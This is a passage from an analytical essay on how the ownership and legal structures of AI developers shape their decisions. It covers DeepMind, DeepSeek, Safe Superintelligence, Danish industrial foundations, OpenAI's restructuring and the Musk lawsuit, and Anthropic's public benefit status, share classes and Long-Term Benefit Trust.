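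Google ended the talks in April 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the outcome as a rejection of DeepMind's plea. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review the laboratory's work. Google had ordinary business reasons to refuse, since it had paid for the research and would have been giving away control of technology it might need. DeepMind's founders could argue, or they could resign, but they had no votes to use against the parent company. (Two people, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet, which owns Google.)

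Only personal influence remained. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former researcher, describes how little it achieved when Google was considering a Pentagon contract. The researcher sent a proposal to Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. By this account, the contract did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The researcher left over the deal and is hardly neutral, but the account is consistent with the legal position, in which Google's management decides which contracts the company signs.

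Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 to focus on science. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, as saying the mission to benefit humanity "does not change". He added that his top priority was the plan for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and that the laboratory had to move with "absolute intention and velocity". Google can appoint whomever it likes to lead DeepMind. If DeepMind had won its independence, its mission might have had some legal protection when its leader changed.

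### DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

A laboratory with a wealthy backer can operate without public shareholders or a technology company as its parent. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had helped to start. High-Flyer trades shares using computer models and already owned thousands of advanced chips. In a 2024 interview with 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money and that its problem was the supply of chips.

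Liang's own aims therefore strongly influenced what DeepSeek did in its first years. In the same interview he talked about curiosity and reaching AGI. He also wanted China to contribute to new technology after years of building on other countries' inventions. Curiosity and national pride can both be very long-term motives, but neither involves counting everyone's interests equally.

DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, which is useful to people everywhere but makes it harder for the company to charge high prices. Liang argued, however, that secrecy protects a developer only briefly and that openness attracts talented staff, so the policy may have hurt his business less than it seems. Releasing models this way also makes later restraint difficult, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Freedom from investors made DeepSeek more open, but there is little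 sign of greater caution as a result.

High-Flyer's money also depends on its trading, so a few bad years in the markets could force Liang to cut research or look for investors, even if DeepSeek were doing well. The Chinese government matters too, because Liang needs its permission to operate.

Safe Superintelligence makes a more explicit claim to independence. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A company with nothing on sale can delay much more easily because it has no customers to lose.

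Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion from venture capitalists within months of its founding, and a further round in 2025 reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Those investors will eventually want a return. Because the company has no sales, it needs investors to keep funding it, so its independence may be weakest when money runs low. The founders' announcement did not explain who holds the votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sutskever could refuse his investors.

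Sutskever refused to sell the company when Meta reportedly tried to acquire it in 2025, although Gross left for Meta. Sutskever's refusal is better evidence of commitment than the announcement, because a sale would probably have made him extremely rich. But later that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might reconsider going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. He said that the work could take a long time and that people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. These reasons could be sincere, but they would also suit an investor who wanted some revenue.

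### Companies that belong to foundations

A founder who worries about changing his mind, or about what his children will do with the company, can permanently transfer a controlling stake to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit with no owners of its own. The foundation's charter usually requires it to keep the company going and spend any surplus on good causes.

Foundation ownership is most common in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, so it relies on super-voting shares, as Zuckerberg does. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still controls the Carlsberg brewery and pays for scientific research.

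*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains why foundations might be patient owners. No heir can sell the shares for personal gain, and nobody can demand dividends for personal use. The foundation also can't normally dissolve itself while its purpose remains valid. To test whether foundations are more patient, the researchers followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies a year. They left out financial firms and very small ones. Because the foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, the researchers also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family businesses.

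| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Compared with family businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets financed by owners' capital rather than debt | 52% | 42% | About 6 points higher after adjustment |
| Companies that closed or lost their independence | 1.5% | 2.8% | No clear difference |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher after adjustment |
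| Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years | 30% | 10% | Also longer-lived |

The differences in debt and survival are large, but the difference in long-term behaviour is small. The index of long-term behaviour combines nine accounting measures of investment, employment and finance. On the investment measures, foundation-owned companies scored higher than other companies in general, but not higher than family businesses. Many unlisted companies did not report their research spending, so the index may miss some long-term investment.

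Foundation owners were also less patient with managers after a loss. In ordinary years, their companies lost fewer senior managers, adjusted for how many they had. After a loss-making year, that difference disappeared, and they lost more managers than family businesses did. Novo Nordisk's foundation stepped in while the company was still profitable. In 2025, after the share price had fallen sharply, the chief executive lost his job, and the foundation's chairman took over the company's board following a dispute with its independent directors.

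Research has not found that foundation-owned companies earn less than others, even though nobody at the top gets rich from their profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises earlier studies as finding them relatively successful at making money, and in 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish ones performed no worse than other companies. However, studies define foundation ownership differently. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022) describes later work by Thomsen and David Schroeder that includes any company whose largest owner is a foundation with at least 10% of the votes. A foundation with 10% may have much less control than Novo Nordisk's.

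One group has produced much of this research, partly with funding from foundations. Thomsen's *Corrigendum* to the 2018 paper adds a missing acknowledgement of grants from nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, and states that the researchers were guaranteed scientific freedom. Some of the publicity claims more than the published numbers show. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that they live "five times longer" than other types of companies, whereas the paper estimates that they are three times as likely to survive past 40 years.

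### Selection, and what survival leaves out

Even the threefold difference probably overstates how much foundations help companies survive, because founders typically donate companies that are already established. If 60 of 100 new companies fail within 20 years, and the founders of ten surviving companies then donate them to foundations, every foundation-owned company has lasted at least 20 years and all 60 failures count as ordinary companies. Foundation-owned companies would appear to last longer even if the foundations had no effect. Thomsen and colleagues accept that the timing of donations explains part of the gap.

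Founders who give their companies to foundations may also differ from other founders. Someone willing to give away a fortune to preserve a company has probably spent decades avoiding debt and looking after its staff. Comparing foundation-owned companies with family businesses removes some of this effect, because many families also want their companies to last. The difference in owners' capital then falls from 11 percentage points to six, and the difference in closures is no longer statistically significant. This suggests that having a committed owner of any kind accounts for much of the result. Isolating the effect of the legal form would require assigning foundations to companies at random, which no founder is likely to accept.

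The same difficulty arises with AI developers. If a laboratory with an unusual structure behaves well, the reason may be the structure, or it may be that the people who chose it would have behaved well under any structure.

Doing well on the measures in these studies also doesn't show that a company serves an impartial goal. Low debt, stable management and survival are good for the company and the people who depend on it, but a company could have all three while harming people elsewhere. A foundation controlled Novo Nordisk throughout the years when the company and its competitors raised the list prices of insulin in the United States. Novo Nordisk announced cuts of up to 75% in 2023, after years of political pressure.

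The foundations are often generous to outsiders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation, for example, pay for research that benefits people who have never bought their companies' products. But the grants come from the companies' profits, so a foundation that wants to give more has a reason to want its company to earn more. A foundation can be impartial in its grants while its company behaves like any other drug maker or brewer.

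A charter that puts the company's survival first can work against an impartial goal. Suppose an AI developer could prevent a serious risk to the public by holding back a model for two years, but the delay carried a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy. An owner who counted everyone's interests equally might accept that chance, but a foundation with a duty to preserve the company would probably tell it to release the model, unless the foundation's charter ranked public safety higher.

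## Legal purpose: nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A developer's founding documents can commit it to a purpose other than profit, much as a Danish foundation's charter does. How far that purpose binds the directors depends on the developer's legal form, which determines what they must consider and who can sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, so the rules below are mainly that state's.

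| Legal form | What directors must do | What they may do | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Serve the stated purpose and pay no profits to those in control | Earn a surplus, pay reasonable salaries, own businesses | Directors and the state's attorney general |
| Ordinary company | Act loyally and carefully for the shareholders | Help outsiders, if they can link the help to the company's own interests | Shareholders |
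| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit | Accept lower profits for the sake of the other two | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

### Why people trust nonprofits

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it. In 1980 the law professor Henry Hansmann argued that this non-distribution constraint helps people trust an organisation when they can't check what they are paying for, a problem he called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates the problem with nursing care and famine relief abroad. Suppose someone gives $100 for famine relief and the organisation spends only $60 on food. The donor will probably never find out. The owner of a for-profit company could keep the other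 $40, but a nonprofit's manager could not take it as profit, so she has less reason to skimp.

The evidence for this is mixed. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. In 40, every statistically significant difference in quality favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every one favoured for-profit homes. But *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating, because a nonprofit manager who gains little from cheating may gain even less from being honest.

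Hansmann's argument fits OpenAI's early years better than its later ones. According to *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, contract failure helps explain why donors prefer nonprofits but causes confusion when applied to customers. OpenAI began with donors, who could not easily check how its researchers used their money, but today it has customers, who can judge whether ChatGPT gives useful answers. Outsiders who neither donate nor buy are the least able to protect themselves, and a nonprofit could please all its customers while putting those outsiders at risk.

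The constraint also makes it harder for a laboratory to raise money from investors, because they want a share of the profits and a nonprofit may not give them one. Many nonprofits do without investors. The law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund note in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that most hospitals and universities are funded mainly by what they earn rather than by donations. But a hospital can borrow against its buildings and its steady income from patients, while OpenAI had no comparable assets or steady income when it decided that it needed far more computing power.

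### OpenAI's conversions, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI promised in its certificate of incorporation to produce technology that would benefit the public, and said it would seek to make that technology open source "when applicable".

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake unless it paid more than that.

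A hundredfold return over ten years is about 58% a year, which very few investments achieve. Until investors came close to the cap, they had the same interest in higher profits as shareholders in any other company. The cap was a plan for an extreme outcome, in which AGI made OpenAI worth more than any company in history. OpenAI also warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and excluded AGI itself from the technology licences that would benefit them.

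OpenAI's 2024 plan would have turned its business into a PBC in which the nonprofit kept a stake but no control. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In early May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still defended the rest of its plan, and in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) its lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

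OpenAI's recapitalisation, which reorganised its ownership, closed on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held 26%. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, which left about 47% for employees and other investors. All shareholders now owned ordinary shares with no cap on their value.

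At the $500 billion valuation of that month, the foundation's 26% was worth $130 billion. Whether it got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example with invented figures, investors have put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and are entitled to everything up to that cap. They would receive the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit would receive the rest. If V is the total value in trillions of dollars, the nonprofit does equally well with a flat 26% when

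V − 1 = 0.26V, which gives V ≈ 1.35

If OpenAI is worth less than $1.35 trillion, the nonprofit is better off with a flat 26% share. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion with the flat share, compared with $4 trillion under the cap. OpenAI's actual caps differed between rounds of investment, so the actual break-even point was different. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which restores part of what it lost. Still, it gave up much of its claim on OpenAI's value in the extreme outcome that the cap was designed for.

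### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the recapitalization, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

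Neither attorney general took OpenAI to court. Jennings credits OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices, and OpenAI said at the time that it had decided after talking to them and to civic leaders. Jennings then negotiated conditions for months before agreeing not to object. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, that the PBC would share the nonprofit's mission, and that it would notify her in advance of significant governance changes. Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) reports that Bonta did not oppose the deal either.

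OpenAI is the clearest case so far of a legal purpose changing what a leading AI developer did. Its leaders and investors wanted a company free of the nonprofit, and two attorneys general with a duty to the public stopped them. But the attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI needed a decision from them. To intervene now, they would have to notice a breach and decide to act on it. An attorney general has many other cases and may lose the next election. Delaware also earns much of its public revenue from companies that register there, which gives its officials a reason not to drive them away.

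Some critics thought the conditions were too weak. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 looks like an attempt to do so, although Altman's reinstatement days later supports Weissman's point.

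No public official has the same role for Anthropic, because it was never a nonprofit and the attorney general's duty to represent beneficiaries does not extend to PBCs.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to the OpenAI nonprofit in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mainly for breach of charitable trust. He argued that his exchanges with the founders had created a trust that bound them to use his money for a charitable purpose, and that they had breached it by building a commercial company. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach.

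Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award up to $150 billion to a charitable trust rather than to him. He also wanted Altman removed from the board, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

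On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit. Because Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, he needed a breach he could not have sued over before August 2021. He pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019.

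The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he won the appeal, a court would still have to decide whether anyone had breached a trust.

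The jury decided only when Musk should have sued, but both sides claimed more than that. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were untrue and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when they did it.

The time limit is a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI added a subsidiary in 2019, took more money from Microsoft in 2023 and replaced its capped stakes with ordinary shares in 2025. A donor who sued after the first step might have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and nothing had gone wrong, but waiting until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline. An attorney general can intervene before a restructuring is complete, as Jennings did, and is better placed than a donor to deal with gradual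 changes.

### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can pay dividends and sell shares like any other. Its certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

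The law does not say how much weight each of the three should have. Suppose a delay would do outsiders $10 billion of good and cost the company $2 billion, and that no rival would undo the benefit. Directors who value a dollar of good to outsiders at 50 cents would count the benefit as $5 billion and delay. Directors who value it at ten cents would count it as $1 billion and release the model. Either board could say truthfully that it had balanced the interests. (OpenAI's directors have less freedom than this in decisions about safety and security, where its agreement with Jennings bars them from considering shareholders' finances at all.)

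Courts will rarely overrule directors' decisions. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that there has been very little public litigation over how directors treat a company's purpose.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, 2% would be worth about $17 billion, so very few investors could bring a case. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so shareholders there need only $2 million in shares, or about one millionth of the company. Listing therefore made Anthropic's directors easier to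 challenge, though a shareholder with $2 million at stake may well sue because the company has made too little money.

Members of the public cannot sue under this law, even if they are the people the company exists to benefit, and directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, so the public may not see the report. The company needs no outside auditor unless its own governing documents require one.

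### Redundant, or useful cover?

Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* consider the public benefit corporation (PBC) form nearly redundant. Courts already defer to the directors of ordinary companies, who can usually find a business reason for doing good. If the board of an ordinary AI company wanted to hold back a dangerous model, it could say that an accident would ruin the company's reputation or bring in harsh regulation, and courts would almost certainly accept that. Directors who cared nothing for the public could also run a PBC for profit with little risk of losing a lawsuit.

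This is convincing for most decisions about products, but less so when directors admit that they are putting something else before the shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court heard a dispute over craigslist, a classified advertising website that was mostly free to use. Its two controlling shareholders had adopted a poison pill to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, which owned about 28% of the shares. The judge struck the pill down, holding that directors who had chosen a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly rejected making money for its shareholders. Delaware had no PBCs until 2013, and as a PBC craigslist would have had a much stronger defence.

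The legal form could also matter when a company is sold. Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which he thinks the directors had no legal right to refuse. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he told the Associated Press. Other lawyers might put the legal point less strongly, since Delaware's courts have let boards block bids they sincerely thought too low. But Twitter's directors could hardly have argued that when their own advisers thought the offer generous, and distrust of Musk as the owner of a public forum would have been a poor legal reason to refuse.

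If Twitter had been a PBC with a suitable purpose, its directors could have refused a fair price because they expected the buyer to harm public debate, but they could also have accepted it. Most of Twitter's shareholders wanted the money, and they would still have elected the directors, so they might eventually have voted out a board that refused. In the delay inequality, PBC status lowers R, the decision-maker's expected loss from removal, only to the extent that this loss comes from lawsuits.

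A PBC's certificate also states that directors need not maximise shareholder value. This may help more in a boardroom than in court, because a company lawyer can no longer end a discussion by saying that the directors have no right to consider outsiders. Anthropic relied on the PBC form in its prospectus when, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

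For Anthropic and OpenAI, unhappy minority shareholders, as eBay was at craigslist, are a more realistic threat than hostile bidders. The public benefit corporation form protects directors who want to be careful from these shareholders, but it does very little to change the minds of careless directors.

### Evidence from other PBCs, and xAI's departure

Few listed companies are PBCs, and the Associated Press notes that they are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Examples are the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems.

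*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), by the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, examines the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and finds most of their statements of purpose too vague and aspirational to have much legal effect. Anthropic's purpose, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, has the same weakness. A director could invoke it to justify releasing a model quickly, so that people get its medical benefits sooner, or holding the same model back for a year. A narrower purpose would be easier to enforce but might be obsolete within a few years because the industry changes so fast.

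PBC status does not seem to deter investors. Veeva had been an ordinary listed company since 2013, so its shareholders had to vote on becoming a PBC. They approved the change in 2021 with about 99% of the votes cast, although some insiders' shares carried ten votes each. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found in another study that ordinary venture capitalists had invested in hundreds of PBCs, mostly in small early rounds. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its PBC status might lead some investors to discount the shares, but other buyers more than made up for any who did.

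As with the demand for Anthropic's shares, investors may think the public purpose is good for business or doubt that it will ever cost much. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using evidence about charters, votes and funding; they would need cases in which the public benefit was expensive and directors had to choose between it and profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that such cases would be the real test, and she wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' safeguards if Chinese competitors offered models with fewer restrictions.

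A company can also give up its status as a PBC. Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for betraying its mission. xAI did not publicly announce the change at the time, and its customers and the public had no say in it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an ordinary company.

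Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares to give up public benefit corporation status, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar. The status therefore lasts only while those who hold the votes support it. Anthropic has tried to protect its purpose from a change in who elects its board. Reuters reports that if the special shares held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust passed to someone with no duty to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

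## Boards and trusts that can overrule investors

Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put the public ahead of profit, but in most such companies the shareholders still choose the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of that choice to a guardian body, a board, trust or foundation with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted one because, although the law let its directors consider outsiders' interests, nobody representing outsiders could appoint or remove those directors.

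A guardian body's strength depends on who can appoint and remove its members, what they may decide, what the company must tell them, and who can sue them for doing too little.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members | The serving trustees, after consulting the company | The Foundation's own directors |
| What it may decide | Who fills a majority of the board's seats | Who fills every seat, plus a veto on safety decisions |
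| What it knows | Advance notice of certain major actions, and other information on request, with exceptions | Most of what the company's board knows, because nearly all its directors sit on that board too |
| Who can remove its members or powers | Fellow trustees, when one-year terms end; a large enough majority of shareholders | No investor |
| Who can sue if it does too little | The company, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders | Mainly the attorneys general |

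Hardly anyone has a motive to sue Anthropic's trustees for being too lenient. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the trust's design, explains the rules on lawsuits. If the trustees kept reappointing directors who rushed every release, the managers would be content and the shareholders would be getting richer, while a person harmed by a rushed model would have no right to enforce the trust. At OpenAI, an attorney general could at least intervene, because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity.

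### Anthropic's five classes of share

When Anthropic listed, it divided voting rights and claims on profits among five classes of shares, according to International Business Times and NDTV Profit reports on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
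| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, enough to elect the other three. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the prospectus's warning that buyers of Class A shares cannot change the outcome of a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

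The founders' power does not shrink when Anthropic sells more shares, because the weight of their single share adjusts, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If all the Class A shares together carry V votes, the Class F share carries

V × 50.1 / 49.9

That comes to about 10.04 billion with 10 billion Class A votes, and about 20.08 billion with 20 billion. Mark Zuckerberg has no such protection at Meta and would lose his majority if the company issued enough ordinary shares.

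Any four of the seven founders can usually decide how to cast the 50.1%, though some decisions need more than four. If the founders can't reach a majority, the 50.1% is generally cast the way Class A holders voted.

Anthropic's founders own much smaller shares of their company than Zuckerberg or Musk do of theirs. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at roughly 2%, and he has said that the other six own about the same. If a delay cost Anthropic $2 billion, each founder would bear about $40 million of it, and outside shareholders could not vote any of them out. In the delay inequality, s and R are both low, which favours restraint if the founders care enough about outsiders. It does not force founders who care less to hold back, and 2% of Anthropic was still worth more than $20 billion when it listed.

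The trust's right to elect a majority of the board would outlast the founders' control. If too few founders remain and the transition period ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The Class A holders then elect the remaining directors.

### How the trust could stop a release

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model and, according to NDTV Profit, they cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. They can only replace directors, so stopping a release would take several steps.

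The trustees would first have to hear about the problem. Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but neither Anthropic's 2023 account nor its lawyers' account mentions model releases among them. The trustees may also ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company can refuse in some circumstances, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They would probably learn of a serious dispute anyway, because they often attend board meetings and advise on safety, according to Weinberg and Pau.

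The trustees would then ask the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the ones they had elected, find replacements and wait for the new majority to vote four to three for a delay. But some board decisions require a supermajority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). If a decision needed five votes out of seven, for instance, the trust's four directors would have to persuade one of the other three.

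Replacing directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent model release. The trust is more likely to influence the board because directors know it can replace them. A director who expects to lose his seat for approving a reckless release has a personal reason to ask for more tests, even if the trustees never intervene. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that it did not expect trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions, but hoped they would give leaders a reason to check models for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market.

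### The slow route to a majority, 2021 to 2026

The documents for Anthropic's 2021 funding round included an early version of the trust, a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. The company spent the time before then testing the legal design and looking for members.

In 2023 Anthropic's board chose five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on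 society grow.

The trust was slow to use these rights. Observers expected it to appoint its first director in autumn 2023, but it did not appoint one, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then Matheny and Christiano had left, and the trust had gone months without replacing either. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written check of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, appears to date the end of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the trust could have elected a majority of the board about 17 months before it did.

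On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. Kreps resigned on 22 May. Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three trust-appointed and three stockholder-elected directors remaining, so the majority had lasted 38 days. The majority promised to the trust in the prospectus is of authorised seats, so a vacancy can leave the board evenly split.

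Outsiders also had trouble telling who the trust's four directors had been. Kingston first supposed the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined the board in February. He later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. If so, the trust needed a founder's vote to outvote the other directors, which would have made it a much weaker check on the founders.

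The trust had vacancies of its own. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three people. Trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares, so they have no direct interest in Anthropic's share price. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nothing suggests this influenced Cuéllar.

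The three remaining trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thinks they may cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but worries that none of them specialises in the risk of losing control of AI. (Bernanke did endorse a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.) Thezvi likewise concludes from the prospectus that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees can hire advisers, but they have to recognise when they need them.

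### Could shareholders undo the trust?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large. If Amazon, Google and a few other investors held most of the votes, they might easily reach that majority. Even without a vote, trustees who feared losing their powers might avoid doing anything that investors disliked. Stein-Perlman added that Anthropic had little to lose by publishing the percentage, so its silence suggested that the figure was embarrassing.

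The trust's designers had already defended the rule as deliberate. Morley and colleagues call it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic said that the trust was an experiment and that "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". The required majority would grow as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

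Investors liked the same feature of this arrangement that worried Stein-Perlman. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them all that it could not.

Stein-Perlman became less worried about the threshold after studying the certificate of incorporation, and tentatively called it very reasonable. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. According to Longterm Wiki, shareholders needed 75% of the voting power to change the trust until about November 2025, and 85% after that. Both figures exclude the trust's own share and non-voting preferred stock. Another route required, among other conditions, 75% of the founders' voting stock.

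The 85% threshold may not have survived the listing, which replaced the old share classes. Libnanews reports only that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if they vote with the employees, whose Class E votes did not exist under the old rules.

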